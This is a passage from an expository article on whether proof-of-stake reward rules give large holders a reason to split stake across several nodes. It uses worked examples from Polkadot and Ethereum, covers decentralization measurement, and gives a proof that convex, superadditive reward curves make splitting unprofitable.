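# Splitting stake across several nodes in stake-weighted reward systems, and whether convex rewards deter it

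## Stake, nodes and the reward rules that connect them

A proof-of-stake network is a computer network, usually a blockchain, whose participants keep a shared record without a central administrator. Each participant's influence depends on their *stake*, the tokens they have locked up in the system. *Nodes*, which many networks call validators, are registered identities with stake behind them. They do the network's work, such as checking transactions and adding them to the record, and the network pays them for it, often in newly created tokens. The *reward rule* is the function that determines each node's pay from the stakes of all the nodes.

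Stake belongs to *holders*, who may be people or firms. A holder can run one node, several nodes or none, and the public record does not show which. *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which stake is on record, but not how much of it belongs to each player, who the players are or how many there are. A large holder can therefore use *splitting*, dividing stake among several nodes that appear independent. Several holders can also use *merging*, combining their stake in one node and sharing what it earns. Whether splitting or merging is worth doing depends on the reward rule.

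### Why influence follows stake and not head count

Giving each node one vote is a problem in an open network because new identities cost almost nothing. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, argued in the Bitcoin white paper that if each internet address carried a vote, anyone who could obtain many addresses could subvert the majority. BSV Blockchain's *One CPU, One Vote* reproduces the passage.

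The general argument is older than Bitcoin. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur considered systems that protect themselves by redundancy, such as by storing copies of a file on several strangers' computers. Redundancy helps only if the computers are different, and if one computer poses as five, all five copies may end up on it. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. Splitting stake across several nodes is one form of this attack.

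Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Remote participants know each other only through messages, and one machine can send messages under any number of names. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who gets enough false identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.

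What remains is to test resources: accept an identity only if it can do something that a small participant could do only once, such as solve a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved two things about such tests that matter here:

- A participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can present ρ identities. Someone with fifty times the minimum computing power can pass the test fifty times over.
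- The test has to cover all identities at the same moment. Otherwise a single participant can use the same resources again and again, and the number of false identities has no limit.

Stake can serve as a resource test because a token locked behind one node cannot back another at the same time. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) describes the general aim as making a participant's control over the system independent of the number of identities it uses. Bitcoin ties control to computing power, and proof-of-stake networks tie it to locked tokens, so even a thousand nodes without the required resource have no influence.

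Stake weighting therefore prevents anyone from gaining votes without adding stake. But Douceur's first result still applies, so a holder with forty times the minimum stake can run forty nodes. Stake weighting by itself gives that holder no reason to run only one.

Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, tried to count people instead of stake, giving each human one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve a set of puzzles in the same two minutes, so one person could rarely keep up more than one account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots did not get through during the period it studied, but operators paid people to turn up and prove they were human, and in exchange took control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards.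 The sums involved were small, between $2 and $14 per account every few weeks. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so this criticism comes partly from inside the project. Checking that each account had a different human behind it turned out to be much easier than checking that those humans acted independently.

### Pools and delegation

Many holders don't want to run a server around the clock. *Delegation* lets them assign their stake to someone else's node in return for part of its reward. A node whose stake comes from several holders is a *pool*, and the person or firm that runs it is its *operator*. In the scheme that Brünjes and colleagues study, the operator first recovers the cost of running the pool, then takes a percentage of what is left. The remainder is split among everyone with stake in the pool, including the operator, in proportion to their stake.

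Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2025) note in *Tullock Contests in the Wild* that validators mostly control stake that others have delegated to them. A node's stake is therefore a poor measure of its operator's wealth. The operator of a very large pool may own almost none of its stake, and a rich holder may not run a node.

### The proportional rule

The simplest reward rule is the *proportional rule*, which pays each node its share of total stake. Suppose the network pays out a fixed pot $R$, total stake is $T$, and one holder owns $s$. The holder can keep all of it in one node or divide it into parts $s_1, \dots, s_m$ that add up to $s$:

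$$\text{one node:} \quad R \cdot \frac{s}{T}$$

$$m \text{ nodes:} \quad R \cdot \frac{s_1}{T} + \dots + R \cdot \frac{s_m}{T} = R \cdot \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_m}{T} = R \cdot \frac{s}{T}$$

The two amounts are equal. Splitting only moves stake between nodes, so $T$ stays the same and the parts add up to the original stake. Nobody else's reward changes either.

In a small example that will also be useful for comparing other rules, one holder has 40 units of stake and sixty others have 1 unit each, for a total of 100 units. The nodes share a fixed pot of rewards.

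Under the proportional rule, the large holder receives 40% of the pot whether it runs one node, two nodes of 25 and 15 units, or forty nodes of 1 unit each. Each small holder receives 1% in every case.

This equality holds for pay before costs, so splitting under the proportional rule loses a little money if each extra node needs its own machine or upkeep. It also holds on average, but not necessarily in every draw of a lottery. Ethereum, for example, picks the node that will add the next block by a lottery in which each node's chance is proportional to its stake. Lotteries and penalties can each give a holder other reasons to split. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025), for instance, models an attacker who commits part of their stake to an attack and keeps the rest out of it under a separate identity.

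### Two separate demands

A designer may want a rule under which nobody gains by splitting, or one under which nobody gains by merging. A rule can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) defines both precisely. Its definitions are written for Bitcoin miners and their computing power, but they apply directly to stake.

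- A rule is *splitting-proof* (the literature says Sybil-proof) if, whenever a holder replaces one node with several whose combined stake is no larger, the new nodes together earn no more than the old one did. This has to hold for every way of dividing the stake and for every arrangement of the other nodes.
- A rule is *merging-proof* (the literature says collusion-proof) if, whenever a group of nodes gives way to a single node with no more than their combined stake, the single node earns no more than the group did.

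The second definition lets the group share its rewards however it likes. Chen and colleagues also use weaker versions, in which members must share the rewards in proportion to their contributions.

*Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization* (2025) applies the first requirement to stake and states it in terms of expected utility, so that the comparison can include a holder's costs as well as the reward.

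The proportional rule is both splitting-proof and merging-proof, since neither splitting nor merging changes anyone's reward. Chen and colleagues show that sharing the pot in proportion to the *square* of each node's stake is splitting-proof but not merging-proof. Under this rule, three holders with 1 unit each would receive a third of the pot apiece. If two of them merge, their joint node has 2 units and a weight of 4 against the third holder's 1, so it collects 80% of the pot, whereas the pair used to collect about 67%. Sharing in proportion to the square root of stake is merging-proof, but holders gain by splitting. Chen and colleagues also prove that, given a few other natural conditions, only the proportional rule is both splitting-proof and merging-proof.

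### Convex, concave and superadditive curves

Squares and square roots are examples of reward curves. A curve $f$ turns the stake of a node into a weight, and the network then divides the pot in proportion to the weights, so that node $i$ receives

$$R \cdot \frac{f(s_i)}{\sum_j f(s_j)}.$$

With $f(s) = s$, this is the proportional rule. When the total reward is fixed, doubling a node's weight does not usually double its reward, because the sum in the denominator grows too.

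On a *convex* reward curve, each extra unit of stake in a node adds more weight than the one before. With $f(s) = s^2$, the first unit adds 1 to the weight, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. A node with 3 units has weight 9, while three nodes with 1 unit each have a combined weight of 3.

On a *concave* reward curve, each extra unit earns less than the one before. With $f(s) = \sqrt{s}$, a node with 1 unit has weight 1 and a node with 4 units has weight 2, so the last three units together add only as much as the first. Splitting the 4 units equally across four nodes would raise their combined weight to 4.

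A curve is *superadditive* if a whole always earns at least as much as its parts, that is, if $f(a+b) \geq f(a) + f(b)$ for all amounts $a$ and $b$. A superadditive curve need not be convex. Suppose a node gets one point of weight for every complete block of 10 units and nothing for the remainder. Two nodes with 15 units each get 2 points in total, while a single node with 30 units gets 3. Combining stake never loses points under this curve, so it is superadditive. It is not convex, because the tenth unit earns a point and the eleventh earns nothing.

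A holder deciding whether to split stake compares the reward from one node with the total reward from several. Superadditivity describes this comparison, unlike convexity, which describes what the next unit of stake earns.

### What a count of nodes conceals

Even when splitting leaves everyone's pay unchanged, it does harm by keeping outsiders from seeing how concentrated the stake is. Suppose the holder of 40 units runs forty nodes of 1 unit each. The public record then shows one hundred identical nodes, each with 1% of the stake, but doesn't show that forty of them have the same owner. The network has only 61 independent parties, and one of them has 40% of the influence.

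Treating nodes as separate entities can cause a large error in the Nakamoto coefficient, a common measure of concentration. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of entities that together make up 51% of a system. Counting each of the hundred nodes as a separate entity gives a coefficient of 51, but the correct value is 12, because the large holder and eleven of the small ones together make up 51%.

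Real networks show similar gaps, even where nobody is hiding anything. According to Coinbase's *Ethereum Validator Performance Report* (2025), the exchange, which stakes on behalf of its customers, ran 120,000 Ethereum nodes with 11.42% of all staked ETH, Ethereum's token. Each node averaged 32 ETH, the standard size at which Ethereum nodes start. On Solana, another large proof-of-stake network, Coinbase held a similar share of the stake, 9.72%, with only 23 nodes in the second quarter of 2026, according to Solana Compass' *Coinbase Q2 2026 Validator Report* (2026).

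Ethereum has since raised the maximum stake that counts in one node to 2,048 ETH. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports the network, says it needs only about 35 signing keys for its own stake at this size. The same stake would need about 2,200 keys in nodes of 32 ETH. Large Ethereum holders can now largely choose how many nodes to run.

Researchers therefore have to group nodes by owner to count the parties that run a network, and *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (2025) warns that data without such grouping can mislead. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) linked nodes to the machines that host them and found that about 27% of the machines hosted a single node, while 11% hosted more than a hundred, often in round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Such technical traces help somewhat, but they don't identify owners, because one firm can rent many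 machines.

Even with good data, it can be unclear what to count as one party. Lido, a service that stakes ETH for its users, had 30 operators running its nodes when *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) examined it. The paper counts each operator separately, which it describes as the optimistic reading, and also gives a pessimistic one.

Delegation adds a more serious risk, because people who delegate choose among pools by name. *Preventing Sybil attacks*, an article by IOHK, the company that designed the Cardano network, gives an example with about a hundred honest pools. An attacker with very little stake registers another 100, 200 or even 500 pools under false names and advertises low fees. Many holders might move their stake to these pools, each thinking they had chosen one small operator among hundreds. The attacker could then control most of the stake in the network for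 the price of running a few hundred servers. IOHK estimated that buying a majority outright would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

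## How a large holder gains by running several nodes

Under the proportional rule, a unit of stake earns the same in any node, so a holder gains nothing by moving stake between nodes. Splitting is profitable when a unit earns enough more in a small node than in a large one to cover the cost of the extra nodes. Several common features of reward rules make small nodes earn more per unit: equal pay for every node, concave reward curves, caps, fixed payments per node, and tiers or bonuses that favour small nodes. Designers often adopt these features to help small participants, and the features would help them if every holder ran only one node.

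### The most profitable node size

Suppose a node with stake $s$ earns $f(s)$ and costs $c$ to run. A holder with total stake $S$ can run $S/s$ nodes of that size, for a total profit of

$$\frac{S}{s}\,\bigl(f(s) - c\bigr) = S \cdot \frac{f(s) - c}{s}.$$

The holder's total stake is fixed, so the best node size maximises $(f(s) - c)/s$, the profit per unit of stake. The holder does best with one node if this ratio rises all the way to $S$, and with many if it peaks at a much smaller size.

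Take a concave curve, $f(s) = \sqrt{s}$, and a cost of 1 per node. The profit per unit of stake is

$$\frac{\sqrt{s} - 1}{s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Its derivative is $-\frac{1}{2s\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{s^2}$, which equals zero when $\sqrt{s} = 2$. The best size is therefore 4 units, at a profit of a quarter per unit of stake. A holder with 100 units has these options, among others:

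| Nodes | Stake in each | Total reward | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 4 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 2 | 70.7 | 50 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Running 25 nodes earns nearly three times as much as running one. Beyond 25, each new node costs more than the reward it adds.

If running a node costs $c$, the best node size on this curve is $4c^2$, so doubling the cost quadruples the best size. But costs have to be very high before a large holder does better with a single node. With 100 units, one node earns more after costs than two nodes of 50 only if each node costs more than about 4.14, or 41% of what the single node earns before costs. At that cost, anyone with fewer than about 17 units would lose money by running a node. A holder with 400 units would still gain by splitting, because their threshold is about 8.3.

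*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version of the test. It compares running one node with every possible way of dividing the same stake among several, and it allows the holder's nodes to affect one another's rewards. To pass, splitting must not raise the holder's profit after any *Sybil cost*, which is the extra amount one holder pays to run several nodes compared with what separate holders would pay in total to run one each. The $c$ in the example is not a Sybil cost, because 25 separate holders would also pay $25c$ in total.

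### Square-root sharing of a fixed pot

When the network divides a fixed pot, a holder's new nodes take some of their reward from the holder's other nodes. Splitting can still pay very well. Consider again the network in which one holder has 40 units and sixty others have 1 unit each, and suppose it shares the pot in proportion to the square root of each node's stake. If the large holder runs one node, its weight is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ against a combined 60 for the others, so its share is

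$$\frac{\sqrt{40}}{60 + \sqrt{40}} \approx 9.5\%.$$

With forty nodes of 1 unit, the holder's weight is 40 and the total is 100:

$$\frac{40}{60 + 40} = 40\%.$$

The holder more than quadruples its income without buying any stake. The gain comes from the small holders, whose shares of the pot fall from about 1.5% each to 1%. The large holder also gains from a more modest split, collecting about 13% with two nodes of 20 units and 25% with ten nodes of 4 units.

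Splitting into forty nodes of 1 unit gives the large holder exactly its proportional share, because all the nodes are then the same size. If the network allowed smaller nodes, the large holder could earn more than its proportional share. With 160 nodes of a quarter of a unit, its combined weight would be 80, and it would collect 57% of the pot if the small holders did not split too. If everyone split down to the same minimum size, rewards would be proportional again, but the network would have many more nodes to support.

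Running costs reduce the number of nodes worth running. If the pot is 100 and each node costs 1, the forty nodes earn 40 and cost 40, leaving no profit. The holder profits most with nine nodes, which together earn about 24 and leave about 15 after costs. A single node would leave about 8.5.

Kwon and colleagues use the square root as their example of a rule that could even out power over time if nobody splits. In the example, a node with 1 unit of stake earns about 6.3 times as much per unit as a node with 40, so the small node catches up if both reinvest their rewards. The rule also gives separate holders no reason to merge. But it needs a Sybil cost to stop the large holder from splitting, and Kwon and colleagues knew of no open blockchain that had found a way to impose one without a trusted party to check identities.

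Charges work the opposite way to pay. A convex charge, meant to fall more heavily on big nodes, gives holders a reason to split, as concave pay does. If a node with stake $s$ owed $s^2/100$, one node with 40 units would owe 16, while forty nodes with 1 unit each would owe 0.4 in total.

### Flat payments, caps and tiers

The same test applies to reward rules that aren't smooth curves. In the table below, each unit of stake earns 1 wherever rewards are proportional to stake, and running a node costs more than zero but less than the cap.

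| Rule | Reward of a node with stake $s$ | Most profitable node size |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional pay | $s$ | All the holder's stake in one node |
| Equal pay $F$ | $F$, once the node reaches the minimum size | The minimum size, if $F$ exceeds the cost |
| Cap at $K$ | $s$ up to $K$, then $K$ | $K$ |
| Base payment $b$ plus proportional pay | $b + s$ | The minimum size if $b$ exceeds the cost, otherwise one node |

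A *cap* is a node size above which further stake earns nothing. A holder with three times the cap can fill three nodes and lose only the cost of running them. Cardano caps its pools this way. Ethereum's earlier limit of 32 ETH per node had the same effect, so firms such as Coinbase came to run many Ethereum nodes.

*Proposal: Maximum Staking Cap per Validator in Story L1* suggests a limit of 15 million tokens per node on the Story blockchain, but notes that an operator could get round the limit by opening more accounts. Story has a limited number of places for active nodes, so the operator's extra nodes could also push other operators out.

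Base payments are the same for everyone and matter most to operators with little stake, but they reward splitting when they exceed the cost of running a node. Each extra node then makes a profit before it has earned anything on its stake, so the holder should open as many as the minimum size allows. If the payment is smaller than the cost, each extra node loses money and the holder keeps to one.

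Tiers can combine several of these effects. A network might draw a committee of nodes at random for each round, regardless of stake, then rank the members by stake and sort them into tiers. Each tier's members divide a preset share of the reward equally. Larger nodes tend to land in better-paid tiers, but smaller nodes earn more per unit of stake, so delegators have a reason to move towards them, and a large holder has the same reason to split its stake across smaller nodes. Ten nodes get about ten times as many committee seats as one, because the draw ignores stake. If a top-tier seat pays 5 and a bottom-tier seat pays 1, a holder would lose by replacing one top-tier node with three bottom-tier nodes but would double its income by replacing it with ten.

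To remove that gain, the designer would have to raise the top tier's pay until a large node earned at least as much per unit of stake as a minimum-size one. Small nodes would then lose the higher yield that the tiers were meant to give them. Under every rule in this section, leaving costs aside, if the smallest nodes earn the best return on stake, a large holder can collect that return by running many of them.

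### Equal pay on Polkadot

Polkadot, a proof-of-stake network whose token is DOT, is the clearest large example of equal pay. It elects a limited set of active nodes and pays them from a common pool once per era, which lasts about a day. According to Polkadot's *Rewards Payout*, last updated in September 2026, the network splits the pool equally among active nodes regardless of the stake behind them. Actual pay varies with the points a node earns for work such as producing blocks, but well-run nodes should end up with similar totals.

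The equal split was deliberate. Cevallos and Gehrlein explain in *Token Economics* that nodes should receive equal pay for equal work. A node with less stake then pays more per DOT, which gives delegators a reason to move to less popular nodes. This is meant to spread stake more evenly and give newcomers a better chance. Creditcoin's *Staking Rewards* also presents the network's equal pay as a way to reduce centralisation. This reasoning works for delegators who move their stake between independent operators, but a holder can also move stake between its own nodes.

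Polkadot's documentation works through exactly this case. Four nodes fill the four available places and share 8 DOT per era, so each receives 2 DOT:

| Holder | Stake | Pay with one node each | Pay after Alice splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Bob | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Carol | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Dave | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Alice splits her 18 DOT between two nodes, with 9 DOT on each. Nodes with more stake have priority, so Dave loses his place and Alice collects two payments. The documentation states that running several nodes can raise returns.

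Alice can't keep gaining by splitting her stake further. If she split it into three nodes of 6, Bob, Carol and Dave would all outrank them, so only one of her nodes would get a place and her income would fall back to 2 DOT. Competition for places sets the minimum size of a node here, and her best plan is to run as many nodes as can each beat the strongest excluded rival.

Splitting her stake raises her pay without raising her risk. Tangle, a network that also pays nodes equally, penalises misbehaving nodes according to their stake. Two nodes of 9 units therefore collect twice the reward of one node of 18, with the same total stake at risk.

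Delegation once gave Polkadot operators another reason to open nodes, because they could charge a commission on each node's equal payment. In mid-2026, Referendum 1909, a vote of DOT holders, fixed commissions at zero. An operator now receives from the common pool only what their own stake in the node earns, like any other backer. A holder like Alice, who can fill several nodes with their own stake, still gains from equal pay, but someone who mainly runs nodes on other people's stake needs income from outside the pool.

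### Polkadot's square-root bonus

The same referendum created that other income, a bonus based on an operator's *pledge*, which is the stake they commit from their own holdings to their own node. Polkadot calls this self-stake. An earlier referendum had introduced a minimum pledge of 10,000 DOT per node. A node's share of the bonus budget depends on its points and on a weight that grows with the square root of its pledge up to a target, then more slowly up to a cap, where it stops growing.

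*Staking Parameter & Budget Configuration Update*, the text of Referendum 1909, justifies the concave curve as a way to keep a few operators with very large pledges from capturing the budget. The curve limits what one very large node can earn, but a very large holder can avoid that limit by splitting the pledge across several nodes. *Proposal: Dynamic Allocation Pool*, the plan behind the reform, suggested a target of 30,000 DOT and a cap of 100,000. With those values, one node with a pledge of 100,000 DOT has a weight of at most 316, while ten nodes with 10,000 DOT each have a combined weight of 1,000.

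A smaller holder's choice shows how much depends on running costs. *Polkadot Staking Changes*, a 2026 post that set out the timetable and budget, planned for 600 nodes and an average bonus of 21,000 DOT a year per node. Suppose the other nodes all have pledges of 30,000 DOT and one holder has 30,000 DOT to place:

- One node with the full 30,000 DOT earns a bonus of 21,000 DOT a year.
- Three nodes with 10,000 DOT each earn about 36,400 DOT between them, because dividing the pledge by three divides each node's weight only by about 1.7.

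The split adds about 15,400 DOT a year. In the discussion under the post, one participant valued 30,000 DOT at about $35,000. At that price, the gain is worth about $18,000, so the split is profitable only if the two extra nodes cost less than about $750 a month each. The nodes also have to win places in the election, which takes far more backing than the minimum pledge. A participant in the discussion of the Dynamic Allocation Pool said each node needs about 1.3 million DOT, most of which has to come from delegators unless the holder is very rich.

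Operators and delegators disagree on whether a node costs more or less than $750 a month. The plan assumed $2,000, which some operators thought too low. In *Validators Up 85%, Nominators Down 70% staking rewards*, a critic argued from server rental prices that the reform had overstated infrastructure costs by an order of magnitude. Someone pointed out in reply that a serious operator also pays for backup machines, monitoring and security. At $2,000 a month the three-way split loses money, but at $200 it is very profitable. Whether splitting is profitable depends on the cost of each extra node, which may be well below the average because an operator can probably share some of the monitoring and staff time across nodes.

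Another part of the plan would weaken this deterrent. It scheduled a flat payment in a dollar-linked token for the end of 2026 to cover each node's running costs. The original proposal used a working figure of $2,000 a month. If the payment covers the full cost of an extra node, the holder keeps the entire bonus from splitting as profit.

While the reform was still under discussion, one critic in *Polkadot Staking Changes* objected that returns were bounded "per validator, not per entity", so any rational operator would run more nodes. A defender of the design accepted that running several nodes is profitable but replied that it always had been, since equal pay already gave every operator a reason to fill as many places as possible. On this view, the minimum pledge is an improvement because each extra node now requires capital, whereas before the change an operator could open one with no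 stake of their own. But a large holder has plenty of capital, so the minimum is a harder obstacle for a small operator opening one node than for a rich one opening ten.

Another participant suggested paying nodes in proportion to their stake, plus a modest base payment so that small operators could survive, and expected this to remove the incentive to run several nodes. By the test above, this works only if the base payment is below the cost of an extra node. A payment large enough to keep a small operator in business could easily exceed that cost.

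Operators' choices fit the incentive but don't prove that it caused them. One operator in the discussion of the original proposal disclosed running six nodes with a total pledge of about 70,000 DOT, or just under 12,000 DOT each. Under the square-root curve, those six nodes have at least 2.4 times the weight of a single node with the same total pledge. This operator was already running them before the bonus existed, when equal pay and commissions were the main reasons to run several nodes.

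### Finding the operators behind the nodes

Splitting is hard to measure because operators hide the cases that matter most. *The Nakamoto Coefficient of Polkadot is At Most 25*, a 2026 forum post, is the most useful attempt for Polkadot, and its estimates fall as the evidence of common control improves. It defines the coefficient as the number of operators who together hold a third of the stake, which is enough to halt the network's agreement process. An earlier, widely circulated figure of 178 came from counting every node as a separate party.

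The post's first correction uses only names that operators have registered on the blockchain. Many operators label their nodes as numbered branches of one identity, and grouping these nodes left 94 named operators. Another 374 nodes were anonymous and were each counted as independent, the most generous assumption possible. The coefficient still fell from 178 to 25.

Grouping the anonymous nodes by the accounts they exchanged payments with lowered the coefficient to 14. This grouping is less certain, because two independent operators may pay the same supplier or use the same exchange. A later update in the same discussion, based on firmer evidence, reported that a single account had held authority over a cluster of 92 to 105 nodes since at least December 2025. That is roughly one in six of the network's active nodes, and it lowers the coefficient to at most 4. The account's holder may not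 own the nodes' stake, since a service company could hold this authority on behalf of several clients. The distinction matters little for the network's safety, because whoever controls the account can direct all the nodes at once.

Other participants have tried to link operators who appear under different names. The forum thread *Validators running multiple identities and flipping commissions in same day* lists payments between supposedly separate operators, and identical transfers that several of them made to their own sub-accounts at almost the same time. A later post says two operators sent funds to the same personal wallet at an exchange. These are allegations, and payments between operators could be ordinary business. The shared wallet is harder to explain, because a personal wallet at an exchange normally belongs to one customer.

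Network traffic can reveal which nodes share a machine. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* monitored the network from four computers for three days, located more than 15% of Ethereum's nodes, and found over 19,000 of them on a single machine. It also found that operators who work for several staking pools run those pools' nodes on the same machine. Sharing a machine is therefore good evidence that nodes have the same operator, though they may well have different owners.

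Any such clue becomes less reliable once rewards depend on it. A participant in the Polkadot debate proposed scoring nodes for independence, based on signs such as simultaneous key changes, matching outages and shared hosting. The reform's defender replied that an earlier programme on the network had given higher scores to nodes in unusual locations, and some operators had responded by faking their locations. A dedicated team had to keep checking the data by hand.

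That defender concluded that delegators have to judge for themselves who is independent. But another contributor, in the discussion of the Nakamoto coefficient, wrote that delegators had not been assessing operators' competence, independence and character, and gave this as a reason to redesign the system. Delegators have little reason to make these assessments, because careful research into an operator takes time, while the benefit of a less concentrated network goes to everyone.

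## How convex reward curves make splitting unprofitable

A convex curve removes the advantage that small nodes have under concave curves, caps and flat payments. A holder who opens a second node starts again at the bottom of the curve, where each unit of stake earns least.

### The proof

Take a convex curve $f$ with $f(0) = 0$, so that an empty node has no weight. On a convex curve, a straight line between any two points never passes below the curve. Draw that line from the origin to the point for a node with stake $a + b$. Its height at $a$ is the fraction $\frac{a}{a+b}$ of $f(a+b)$, and its height at $b$ is the remaining fraction. The curve lies on or below the line, so

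$$f(a) \leq \frac{a}{a+b}\, f(a+b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(b) \leq \frac{b}{a+b}\, f(a+b).$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so adding the inequalities gives

$$f(a) + f(b) \leq f(a+b).$$

This inequality is called superadditivity. More than two nodes can be combined one pair at a time, and no step lowers the total weight, so a single node has at least as much weight as any set of nodes with the same stake. If the curve has no straight stretches, the inequality is strict and every split loses weight, as *On the existence of aggregation functions with given super-additive and sub-additive transformations* (2016) shows. The proportional rule is a straight line, which is also convex, but the two sides of its inequality are equal.

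Without the condition $f(0) = 0$, splitting can be profitable even under a convex curve. The curve $f(s) = s^2 + 1$ is just as convex as $s^2$, but it adds 1 to every node's weight regardless of stake. A node with 1 unit of stake has weight 2, while two nodes with half a unit each have a combined weight of 2.5.

Dividing the first inequality by $a$ gives $f(a)/a \leq f(a+b)/(a+b)$, so weight per unit of stake never falls as a node grows. Mathematicians call such a curve star-shaped. *From inequalities involving exponential functions and sums to logarithmically complete monotonicity* (2020) states that convex curves of this kind are star-shaped and that star-shaped curves are superadditive. Because the ratio never falls, no node size beats the holder's whole stake in the earlier test for the best size.

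### Sharing a fixed pot

When a network divides a fixed pot $R$, a node's weight is not yet its pay. Let $w$ be the combined weight of one holder's nodes and $W$ the weight of everyone else's. The holder receives

$$R \cdot \frac{w}{w + W} = R \left(1 - \frac{W}{w + W}\right).$$

Splitting leaves $W$ unchanged and, on a superadditive curve, can't raise $w$. A lower $w$ makes the subtracted fraction larger, so the holder's reward can't rise either. This holds for any positive $W$, so a holder doesn't need to know how many rivals there are or whether they have split their own stake. This is why the sum-of-squares rule in the paper by Chen and colleagues is splitting-proof.

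Per-node running costs make splitting even less profitable. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) note in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* that a rule that is splitting-proof when extra identities are free remains so when they cost money.

The converse also holds. If $f(a+b) < f(a) + f(b)$ for some pair of amounts, a holder with exactly $a + b$ gains by splitting, whatever the others do. So when extra nodes are free and the network shares a pot by weight, a rule is splitting-proof exactly when $f$ is superadditive, which is a weaker condition than convexity.

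### What convexity adds

Niculescu (2025), in *Old and New on Strongly Subadditive/Superadditive Functions*, identifies the difference. A continuous curve is convex with $f(0) \leq 0$ exactly when it is superadditive and also satisfies

$$f(x+y+z) + f(z) \geq f(x+z) + f(y+z)$$

for all non-negative amounts. Consider two nodes with stakes $x+z$ and $y+z$. Moving $x$ from one to the other leaves nodes with $z$ and $x+y+z$, and the inequality means that this move never lowers the total weight. Convexity therefore covers partial consolidation, where both nodes stay open but become more unequal. A splitting-proof rule only has to ensure that *complete* consolidation is at least as good as any split.

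A reward curve can make splitting unprofitable without being convex. One such curve gives one point for each complete block of 10 units. The holder never gains by splitting, but someone who already has two nodes could lose rewards partway through combining them. Two nodes with 10 units each earn 2 points in total. If the holder moves 5 units from one to the other, the nodes have 5 and 15 units and earn only 1 point in total. Moving the remaining 5 units brings the total back to 2. On a convex curve, moving stake from the smaller node to the larger one never reduces the total reward.

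A concave curve can also be superadditive over a limited range if small nodes earn nothing. Motepalli and Jacobsen (2025), in *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus*, propose weighting nodes by the square root of their stake, with a limited number of places for active nodes. The stake of the last candidate to get a place becomes the minimum. In their example, the minimum is 3 and a holder has 4 units:

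- One node with 4 units has weight 2.
- Two nodes with 2 units each earn nothing.
- Nodes with 3 and 1 units have a combined weight of about 1.73, even if the node with 3 qualifies.

A holder without enough stake for two qualifying nodes does best with one, even though the curve is concave wherever the reward is above zero. Once a holder has enough stake for two, splitting increases their total weight. With 8 units, one node has a weight of about 2.8, while two nodes of 4 units have a combined weight of 4. To deter these holders from splitting, Motepalli and Jacobsen rely on a Sybil cost, which they calculate must grow with the square root of the holder's stake.

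### Power curves and the size of the loss

The proof shows that splitting on a convex curve doesn't pay, but not how much it costs. For a power curve, $f(s) = s^g$, the answer is simple. If a holder divides $s$ equally among $K$ nodes, their combined weight is

$$K \left(\frac{s}{K}\right)^g = K^{1-g}\, s^g,$$

which is $K^{1-g}$ times the weight of a single node. The factor is the same for rich and poor holders. With $g = 2$, ten nodes have a tenth of the weight of one, and with $g = 1.5$ they have about 32%. With $g = 0.5$, the square root, they have about 3.2 times as much.

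Economists call this way of sharing a prize a Tullock contest. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) uses a version in which each contestant's expected share of the prize is proportional to a power of their effort. Contestants can't recover their effort, whereas a holder normally gets their stake back, but this difference doesn't affect the comparison between one node and several.

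When $g$ is above 1, an equal split reduces a holder's weight more than an unequal one. If $g = 2$, dividing 40 units into two nodes of 20 halves the weight, from 1,600 to 800, while dividing them into 39 and 1 reduces it by only about 5%, to 1,522. A holder who wants a second identity for some other reason can therefore limit the loss by keeping the second node small.

Sharing a fixed pot reduces the loss further. In the network where one holder has 40 units and sixty others have 1 unit each, the large holder's share of the pot is:

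| Exponent $g$ | One node of 40 | Two nodes of 20 | Ten nodes of 4 | Forty nodes of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 49% | 47% | 43% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 75% | 57% | 40% |
| 2 (squares) | 96% | 93% | 73% | 40% |

When each node's weight is the square of its stake, the large holder has a weight of 1,600 with one node, against a combined 60 for the small holders, and collects $1600/1660 \approx 96\%$ of the pot. If it splits its stake equally between two nodes, their combined weight is 800 and it collects $800/860 \approx 93\%$. With forty nodes it receives 40%, as it did under the square-root rule.

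Splitting into forty nodes cuts the holder's income by more than half from the 96% of the pot it would get with one node, but it still earns as much as it would under the proportional rule. The penalty for splitting is the loss of a large bonus for being big, and the small holders pay for that bonus. Each of them receives 1% of the pot under the proportional rule but only about 0.06% under the squares rule if the large holder runs one node, so they also have a strong reason to merge.

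No choice of curve avoids this. A curve makes an equal split into $K$ nodes unprofitable if $f(s) > K f(s/K)$. Dividing both sides by $s$ gives

$$\frac{f(s)}{s} > \frac{f(s/K)}{s/K}.$$

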